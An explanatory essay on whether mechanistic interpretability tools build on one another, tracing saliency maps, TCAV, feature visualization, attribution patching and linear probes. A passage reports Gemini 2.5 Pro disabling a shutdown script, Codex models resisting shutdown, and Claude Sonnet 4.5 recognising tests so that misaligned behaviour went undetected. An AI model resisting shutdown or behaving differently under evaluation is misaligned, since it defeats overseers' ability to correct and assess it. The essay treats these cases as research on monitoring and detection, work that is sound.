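# Do interpretability tools build on one another?

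## What would it mean for interpretability tools to compound?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and how they turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that examines a network's internals, meaning its learned weights and the numbers it computes with them between input and output. Over the past decade researchers have built many tools for this. Some share parts, some need other tools to run, and some have largely dropped out of use. Whether these tools compound matters to anyone deciding what to build next, because if they do, a tool made this year makes next year's questions easier to answer. Otherwise, most toolmaking loses its value when the next method arrives.

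Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "it" can take up something from "the dog" several words earlier. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. If one leaves out a normalisation step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer $\ell$ computes

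$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the sum once attention has made its contribution. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split an activation into the contributions of all the earlier components.

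The individual units of a network, its neurons, are hard to study because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the model being about to refuse a request. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations. The projection $\phi^\top h$ of an activation vector $h$ then measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should change the model's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

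The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation for why a single neuron responds to several concepts. Activations with $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but a network could store many more features if their directions overlapped slightly. Each neuron would then take part in many features. The hypothesis remains unproven for large language models. The survey reports that Lecomte and colleagues showed neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Many recent tools still assume both linear directions and superposition, so they would share any failures that those assumptions cause.

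The main tools are these.

- A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read a chosen property from activations.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.
- A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, so that it can stand in for the layer's computation.
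- A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary that several layers or several models share.
- An attribution graph charts, for one prompt, which features contributed to which others and to the output.
- A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour.
- An activation-to-text tool is a model that describes another model's activations in ordinary language.
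- An investigator agent is a language model that uses a set of tools to study another model and reports what it finds.

White-box tools read or change a model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher might reword the prompt or read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Black-box tools usually take little effort, so a white-box tool has to work better to justify the extra effort.

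### Five things that can happen to a tool

Biologists and anthropologists disagree about whether any species besides humans has a culture that accumulates, so they have had to define accumulation carefully. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets four core conditions: an individual changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that one improvement follows another. Meerkat pups that learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs fail the last condition, because no meerkat then improves on the habit. Homing pigeons meet all four. Sasaki and Biro flew pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a naive one, and after five generations the pairs flew shorter routes than control birds. But a pigeon's route can only improve towards one fixed optimum, while human technology has no such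 limit. Mesoudi and Thornton attribute this difference to further properties, including traits that depend on earlier traits and the recombination of separate lineages.

The scheme, adjusted somewhat for research tools, gives three ways for tools to build on one another and two ways for a tool to fall out of use.

A later tool inherits from an earlier one when it keeps a working part of it, such as its loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or its way of labelling features. Showing inheritance requires evidence that both tools use the same objective or procedure and that the later researchers took it from the earlier work. Barez and colleagues describe inheritance when they write that SAEs build directly on decades of research into sparse coding. They make a weaker claim about today's circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that carry out one computation, writing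 only that it resonates with early work that extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks. That similarity could equally be rediscovery, in which researchers develop an idea again without drawing on the earlier work. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many specialists in natural language processing criticised mechanistic researchers for "rediscovering" methods that the specialists already used, although probing did pass from the language processing community to the mechanistic one.

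Dependence is a stricter relation, in which researchers cannot build or run the later tool without the earlier tool or its released files. An attribution graph whose nodes are dictionary features depends on the sparse dictionary, because without the dictionary it has no nodes. The standard pipeline for labelling SAE features does not depend on SAEs, although it looks like an outgrowth of them. In this pipeline, one language model reads texts that activate a feature and proposes a description, and another predicts activations from the description to check it. SAE research inherited the procedure from Bills and colleagues, who developed it in 2023 for single neurons, and it still runs on neurons without a dictionary.

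Two tools combine when they achieve more together than either does alone. Showing this takes an experiment with at least three arms (one tool, the other tool, both) and the same total effort in each. The experiment should measure uplift, the gain in success when the same investigator adds a tool. A paper that merely uses several tools gives much weaker evidence. Similarly, Youn and colleagues (cited by Mesoudi and Thornton) found that the share of patents combining two or more earlier patents has grown since 1870, which shows that inventors joined existing ideas but not how much this helped.

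A tool's use declines whether it is replaced or abandoned, so a count of papers can't distinguish the two. A tool is replaced when another does its job better, and the evidence is a direct comparison on that job, followed by a decline in the old tool's use. Abandonment means that researchers stop pursuing the job and no successor does it comparably well. A field that replaces a tool still makes progress on the job, whereas abandonment leaves a gap that may or may not be worth filling. More than one of these outcomes can apply to the same tool, as when researchers stop using it but keep its loss function.

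### Tools, knowledge and research capability

Researchers can improve a tool every year without knowing more about neural networks or being able to find out more, because the measure they use to judge improvement may be a poor one. Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity. The SAEs were improving by that measure, but the team wrote in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it did not know what a lower but still non-zero error implied about what the SAEs could do.

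*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* distinguishes between refining techniques that exploit a given set of phenomena and exploiting an ever larger number of phenomena, and attributes the diversity of human culture to the latter. In interpretability, a dictionary with lower error is a refinement, while a tool that reveals something researchers couldn't observe before expands the set of questions they can ask.

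Knowledge may accumulate at a different pace from tools. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps by which a local finding could become part of a cumulative science of mechanisms. A successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not whether the model uses it. If deleting a component changes the model's behaviour, that shows the component matters but not what it does, and other components may partly compensate for the loss. A researcher then has to work out how the components depend on each other and which parts of the account still hold for a different model or training run. The paper cites evidence that independently trained SAEs can disagree about individual features while the subspaces those features occupy remain reproducible. A list of features from one SAE may therefore be of little use to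 someone working with another, even though a finding about the subspace would carry over.

How much such knowledge the field has so far is a matter of judgement. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical principles. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) considers the objection that general knowledge hardly matters if automated tools can easily be rerun on every new model. It answers that a theory of what makes two models alike would itself be a sign of progress, and that researchers with findings on thousands of separate models would still need terms in which to compare them. These answers defend the value of general knowledge, but they don't rule out that tools could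 develop without it.

Research capability is the range of questions a researcher can answer for a given effort. It is the hardest of these quantities to measure and probably the one that matters most to a practitioner. A clean test would give researchers the same question and budget but different tools. An auditing game comes close, though it can still mislead. In these games, one group plants a behaviour in a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. In the game that Marks and colleagues ran, the investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents gave the hidden goal away. The DeepMind team praises this game but notes that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search".

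Comparisons over time are also difficult because the models change along with the tools. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the December post, Nanda says that some of the best recent work became possible only when models grew capable enough to show the behaviour being studied. Researchers can therefore answer new questions without better tools. But the team finds that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps and reason at length, so tools can improve from year to year and still fall behind the models they are meant for.

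### What different researchers expect to carry over

In its post, the DeepMind team announced that it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, where it had found progress disappointing, to working on whatever problems it thinks will help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. A project now starts from a goal the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested. Because the goal concerns future models, researchers cannot study it directly, so they pick a proxy task, which is an objective task on present models where success would be real evidence of progress towards the goal. Projects that start from curiosity get a fixed period, ideally two weeks, after which researchers must find a proxy task that confirms their findings or move on. The team is aware that a method can succeed on a proxy task without advancing the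 goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models which write "I should lie now" would score well but miss strategic deception.

The team recommends choosing a method last and starting with the simplest ones: prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends designing something new only after these have failed. In the team's own example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown came first. The model then always complied. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with such an instruction.) The team's favourite white-box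 success used a method almost as simple. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, derived from one contrasting pair of prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better, although they took far more work to produce.

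The team's remarks on whether the field's work accumulates are mixed. It says the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to important problems outside reverse-engineering, and it welcomes people who build infrastructure and datasets for later work. It also says that whether a method is simple depends on what a researcher already has, so someone with trained transcoders and an easy way to generate attribution graphs should treat them as a standard tool. But when discussing whether present work would still apply if AGI were very unlike today's language models, it says that much of what the field does "doesn't transfer well" in any case, and it names superposition as one of the topics that have stayed relevant.

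If interpretability tools compound, each generation of tools makes the next easier to build or more powerful. A researcher with the accumulated set can then answer more questions for the same effort than one with only the best single tool. Skills could transfer even if this stronger claim were false, so none of the above is an argument that tools compound.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary published in AI Frontiers that May. They argue that the field's findings have regularly caused excitement but none has "stood the test of time", and they want less money and talent to go into it. They mainly criticise the findings, and they do not reject all work on internals. They favour methods that read and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons, a family that includes steering vectors.

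Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that researchers should prefer knowledge that applies beyond current models, because AGI will probably look very different from them. The better researchers understand why a safety method works, he says, the better they can tell whether it will keep working. He compares shallow methods to debugging code with scattered print statements, and rigorous understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows at once how many assumptions were wrong. Gao still accepts feedback from measurement. Barez and colleagues describe his programme as starting with loose standards for whether a circuit really explains a behaviour, then tightening them as methods improve. He also expects the work to build on itself, with recurring patterns in small models helping researchers understand larger ones. A fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model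 from 2018, would in his view teach them a lot about how to produce an interpretable GPT-2.

Gao also claims compounding, but mainly of knowledge. This compounding requires networks to resemble each other in the right respects. Barez and colleagues find support for the view that separately trained models learn similar algorithms, but less for the view that they encode those algorithms in the same internal representations. They warn that if only the algorithms recur, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

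## What survived of the tools built before language models?

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while he and others at OpenAI were studying image classifiers. At that time, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, machine learning mostly meant classifying images, and interpretability mostly meant highlighting the pixels that mattered to a classification. Olah wanted a name to distinguish his work on circuits from these methods, which many researchers had begun to distrust. His group turned to language models in 2021. Enough time has passed to see which of the older tools researchers kept.

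Most of the older tools were for studying convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across an image. Each filter, or unit, produces an activation map, which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. The last layer gives each class, such as "zebra", a score called a logit.

### Saliency maps and the sanity checks

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance to one class score. The simplest version uses the gradient $\partial S / \partial x_i$, which measures how much the score $S$ would change if pixel $x_i$ changed slightly.

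The gradient can miss a cause completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit for an output that depends entirely on it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient at every point on a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

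$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and zero along the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and the input's attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

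Sundararajan and colleagues argued for this formula from axioms because they did not trust any experiment they could think of. If scrambling the pixels that a map ranks highest lowers the class score, the map may be right, or the score may have dropped because the network had never seen an image with scrambled patches. The formula came from economics, where Aumann and Shapley had published it in 1974 as a way to divide the cost of a project among its participants. The 2017 paper also claimed that the formula was unique in certain respects, but other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave the claim a firmer basis without changing the formula. They presented four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

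None of these axioms guarantees that a person looking at a map will learn anything about the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a weaker requirement, that the map should depend on what the network has learned. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the original at each stage. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others alone. In their second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network to memorize them. If a map looks much the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't explain how images relate to labels.

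The methods fared very differently.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | Weights the activation maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient | Passes |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image | Changes substantially when the labels are shuffled |
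| Gradient × input; integrated gradients | Multiply the gradient, or its average along a path, by the input | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Fails |

The mixed result shows how easily a map's appearance can mislead. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of a network, the integrated-gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline. The ranking of pixels also still resembled the original if they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. Once they took the sign into account, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image is visible in the map regardless of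 what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation behaves much like an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained model, but another group had already used it in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound scans.

Later accounts often oversimplify these results. Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, treat saliency maps as one method whose output "barely changed" when a network's layers were set to random values. That is true of the two guided methods but not of the plain gradient or GradCAM. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) accurately reports that "some saliency methods" failed, and names the two guided ones.

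Even a method's failure on these checks may depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomization on tasks built from images that each held two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, and the paper concludes that the checks give no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees more closely with the original and finds that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomized weights. The checks seem to have ruled out guided backpropagation for ordinary photographs, but not the plain gradient.

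### From pixels to concepts

A saliency map explains one image at a time, and its user has no say in which concepts it picks up. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, lets the user choose the concept and gives an answer for a whole class. To ask whether stripes matter to "zebra", a researcher collects images of striped things and some random images, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at layer $l$. The concept vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The researcher then computes how the class score $h_k$ responds when the activation $f_l(x)$ moves slightly in that direction:

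$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l.$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of images in a class for which the derivative of the class's logit along the concept vector is positive. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues train the concept classifier about 500 times, each time against different random images. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

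The results mostly matched common sense, with red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also exposed biases, such as a "female" concept counting toward the class "apron". Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the network relied on the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it gave weight to a kind of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade, which was consistent with the fact that it often graded mild cases too high. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would want to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

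In the same paper, saliency maps barely helped people judge what a network relied on. The researchers wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the captions were correct, and trained a network on each version. They then removed the captions to estimate whether each network relied on the picture or the text, and TCAV scores followed this estimate closely. They also showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how much each network relied on the picture and how much on the caption. The participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they felt very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The comparison with TCAV isn't quite even, because the participants never saw TCAV scores and the researchers were testing their own invention. But one of the two map types was SmoothGrad, which changed substantially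 in the shuffled-label test, so a map can depend on the trained network and still give a viewer almost no information.

TCAV answers questions about concepts that somebody has thought to test. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, worked in the other direction and searched a list of 1,197 visual concepts for the best match to each unit. They assembled a dataset, Broden, in which human labels mark objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For unit $k$ they keep only the places where its activation lies in the top 0.5%, which gives a mask $M_k$ for each image. They compare this with the labelled region $L_c$ for concept $c$ by intersection over union:

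$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04, where a perfect match scores 1. This is a low bar, but they report that other thresholds leave the relative order of networks unchanged. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units detect.

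Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are worth studying. They randomly rotated the activation space of the fifth layer, so that each new "unit" mixed all 256 old ones. A rotation loses no information, and with a matching adjustment in the next layer, the network would classify exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In that network, at least, individual units match human concepts far better than arbitrary directions do.

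### Pictures that excite a unit

Feature visualization needs no labelled data. It starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it so that a chosen unit responds more strongly, until something like fur or a wheel appears. Researchers refined the method for over a decade, largely by adding constraints that made the images look more natural.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) measured how well people could predict a unit's response to new images after seeing examples of what excites it. With synthetic pictures, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same unit, they were more accurate, faster and more confident. The advantage held for experts and lay people and in most layers. A researcher who already has a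 dataset can find such photographs by sorting its images by how strongly they activate the unit, without any optimisation.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and asked whether the pictures have to reflect what a unit does with real images. They added four units to a trained classifier and connected them to two existing units, one responding to feathers and the other to donuts. One of the new units distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with over 99% accuracy and switches the circuit between two behaviours accordingly. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs can then produce a visualization of a donut, or of the Mona Lisa. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same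 picture, with no change in accuracy.

Few people would sabotage a network like this, though a company facing an audit might. More troublingly, Geirhos and colleagues report that ordinary networks mostly process visualizations along different paths from natural images. They also prove that feature visualization can be guaranteed reliable only for a very small set of functions, so there is no such guarantee for a network we know nothing about in advance. They still consider the method useful for exploring hidden representations, and they hope that building networks with suitable constraints will make it more trustworthy.

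Real examples can also mislead, because the ones that most activate a neuron can depend on the dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They took sentences from four sources and looked at the ten from each that most activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and often opened with a date, while those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each set of examples alone would have supported a confident label for the neuron.

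Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated 20 of the 25 neurons they examined, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions in activation space, which mix all the neurons, looked just as meaningful, with patterns in 27 of 33.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. Each source of text occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each source. Similar sentences also lie close together throughout the space, so any group of extreme sentences will tend to share a theme. Finally, people see patterns that are not there, and some annotators found far more patterns than others. The researchers also found some directions along which the frequency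 of particular words rose or fell steadily in all four sources, so the study does not show that directions in BERT are meaningless. They recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

This result seems to contradict the rotation experiment on AlexNet, where arbitrary directions matched far fewer concepts than units did. The two studies used different kinds of network, but their different measurements probably matter too. A unit's intersection over union falls with every labelled region it misses and every unrelated region it marks. A neuron's ten top sentences can share a theme however it behaves on the rest of the corpus, so that test is much easier to pass.

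### What the later tools kept

Gradient attribution has the clearest descendants. To find the parts of a language model that produce a behaviour, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output moves. Every component needs a separate run, which becomes expensive when there are many thousands. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass:

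$$\Delta m \approx (a_1 - a_2)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=a_2},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are a component's activations in the two runs and $m$ is the measured output, such as the difference between two logits. This is essentially the old product of gradient and input. Hidden activations take the place of pixels, and a second prompt takes the place of the black image.

The old flaw came along with it. Take the flat function from the start of this section and patch its input from 2 to 0. The output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Researchers repaired the flaw with the old remedy as well. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) had already shown how to apply integrated gradients to a hidden layer, and in 2024 Michael Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradient over points between the two prompts. They called the result edge attribution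 patching with integrated gradients, where an edge is a connection between two components, so the debt is explicit. (Attribution graphs compute their edges in a related way.)

The change of setting also removed a long-standing problem with saliency maps. Researchers had little to check a map against because, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes, nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a photograph is. Attribution patching estimates the result of an experiment that researchers can run, so they can patch a sample of components properly and count how often the estimate was wrong. This is a strong case of inheritance, and it counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that nothing from this period has lasted. Of the saliency methods, only the guided ones were more or less refuted. Pixel maps lost their central place mainly because the field turned to language, where,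 according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers borrowed saliency methods only occasionally and relied more on probes, attention patterns and the study of individual neurons.

TCAV's legacy is harder to trace. Its concept vector comes from a linear probe, but linear probes predate it. Kim and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's 2016 linear classifiers as support for their approach, and language researchers were training probes that same year. Steering vectors look more closely related, because the TCAV derivative measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of the concept vector to an activation, and steering adds a large amount. Saphra and Wiegreffe, however, trace steering to the word-vector arithmetic that became popular in 2013, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". TCAV therefore looks more like a relative of both tools than their source. TCAV's own measure, the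 share of inputs with a positive derivative, does not seem to have become standard for language models. Researchers who want to know whether a model uses a direction now tend to change the activation and observe the result, a more direct test that replaced TCAV's measure without refuting it.

Network Dissection could not be applied to text unchanged, because sentences have no pixel masks and no fixed list could cover what a language model represents, but its central idea appears in later tools. In 2022 a group including Bau and Antonio Torralba, who had both worked on Network Dissection, built MILAN, which writes a phrase describing the image regions where a unit is active instead of choosing from a list. Researchers from the same circle later built MAIA, an agent that also runs experiments on units. The labelling pipeline of Bills and colleagues scores a description by how well it predicts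 where a neuron fires, much as Network Dissection scored labels by intersection over union. The shared researchers make it fairly clear that MILAN built on Network Dissection, but the language pipeline's resemblance to it could be rediscovery. In either case, researchers continued to describe what units respond to but replaced the fixed vocabulary, a change that the move to text forced in large part.

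Labelling a unit by its top examples has hardly declined, although it is the practice that a refutation should have discouraged most. Two years after the BERT study, Bills and colleagues still built their pipeline on top-activating texts. The pipeline's check on each description offers some protection, since the label "questions about songs" would predict neuron 221's activations badly on Wikipedia. But this works only if researchers score the label on texts from several sources, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had recommended.

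Barez and colleagues credit feature visualization with laying the foundation for the Circuits programme, the series of studies in which Olah's group traced how image features combine. The programme's aim of finding features and the connections between them now guides much work on language models, but feature visualization itself mostly did not carry over. Text is a sequence of separate tokens, so it can't be adjusted little by little as an image can, although a few researchers tried to generate inputs for language neurons anyway. Refutation is also an unlikely cause, because Olah's group moved to language in 2021, two years before the study by Geirhos and colleagues appeared. Real examples replaced synthetic ones for labelling units, and Borowski's experiment suggests that they work better, at least for images.

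Researchers who still work on images have kept more of the older tools. TCAV was popular enough by 2021 that *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) developed adversarial attacks against it and similar tools, and the paper lists several groups that applied it. This is weak evidence about practice today, but no later result has undermined TCAV the way the sanity checks undermined guided backpropagation. Saliency maps also remain in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to produce its own maps. It tests them with the procedure of Adebayo and colleagues, randomizing the network's layers and correlating the new maps with the old. The similarity is low, as it should be. Geirhos and colleagues cite the value of those checks for saliency maps as a reason to devise one for feature visualization. The test is still used after some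 of the methods it was built to examine have fallen out of use, and it has spread to tools that its inventors never tried it on.

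## Why are linear probes still in use?

Researchers used linear probes before Kim and colleagues built TCAV on them, and still use them today. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probing to studies from 2015 onwards that tested whether a layer's activations contained, for example, a word's syntactic category or the length of a sentence. This work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Newer tools have appeared since, yet in January 2026 Google and Anthropic published accounts of probes that screen for misuse of their commercial models. Probes may have lasted because researchers kept improving them, or because nothing newer did the same job as well.

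### How to build a probe

A researcher collects examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, then runs the model on each one and saves its activations at one layer, usually after trying several to find the best one. Each prompt produces one activation vector per token, so the researcher also has to choose how to pool them. Common choices are to keep only the last token's vector, average over all tokens, or score every token and take the highest score. The probe then computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ from the pooled vector $x$ and turns it into a probability, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

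Researchers commonly find the direction $w$ in one of two ways. They subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, or they use logistic regression, which adjusts $w$ and $b$ to maximize the probability the probe gives the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose activations have two dimensions, with two harmful prompts at (0, 1) and (4, 5) and two harmless ones at (0, −1) and (4, 3). The class averages are (2, 3) and (2, 1), so the difference of means is (0, 2). The difference-of-means probe therefore uses only the second coordinate, and its boundary is halfway between the averages, at 2. It misclassifies two of the four prompts, because the harmful (0, 1) lies below the boundary and the harmless (4, 3) lies above it.

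Logistic regression finds the direction (−1, 1), which subtracts the first coordinate from the second. With weights of (−2, 2) and $b = 0$, both harmful prompts score 2 and both harmless ones score −2, giving probabilities of harm of 0.88 and 0.12. The first coordinate takes the same values in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about harm. But it shifts the second coordinate, and logistic regression corrects for the shift.

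### Information a model has but may not use

The oldest objection to probes is that a model may not use the information they find. A probe flexible enough to learn the task from its training labels can also succeed when the layer contains little of interest.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model has learned or what the probe has memorised. To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word gets which. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on real tags and 70% on random ones has a selectivity of 27 points. If it scored 92% on the random tags, its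 selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 97% would be poor evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to be more selective than probes with extra layers, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

Selectivity still doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed amnesic probing to test this by deleting the information and observing how the model behaves without it. They train a linear probe, remove its direction from every activation, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe can recover the property. In the example above, removing the direction (−1, 1) moves the harmful prompts to (0.5, 0.5) and (4.5, 4.5) and the harmless ones to (−0.5, −0.5) and (3.5, 3.5). All four points now lie on one line, and no single cut separates the classes. The model then continues its computation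 with the altered activations. If its predictions get worse than they do when random directions are removed, the property mattered. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it hurt the model's predictions. Activation patching and steering also test causes by altering activations.

The objection matters much less to a company that only wants to flag harmful requests, because a monitor only needs the information to be present, even if the model doesn't use it. But if the harmful training examples happen to share an irrelevant feature, the probe may rely on that feature and fail on new data that lacks it. Several researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to handle such a change between training and later data, called a distribution shift, better than ordinary probes.

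### Probes against sparse autoencoders

The reasoning was that an SAE's features correspond to recognisable concepts, so a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page. Its SAE probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The comparison methods used the raw activations and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

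With this many methods and datasets, SAE probes were bound to win somewhere by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data for each task, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the practitioner's results on test data. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without SAE probes.

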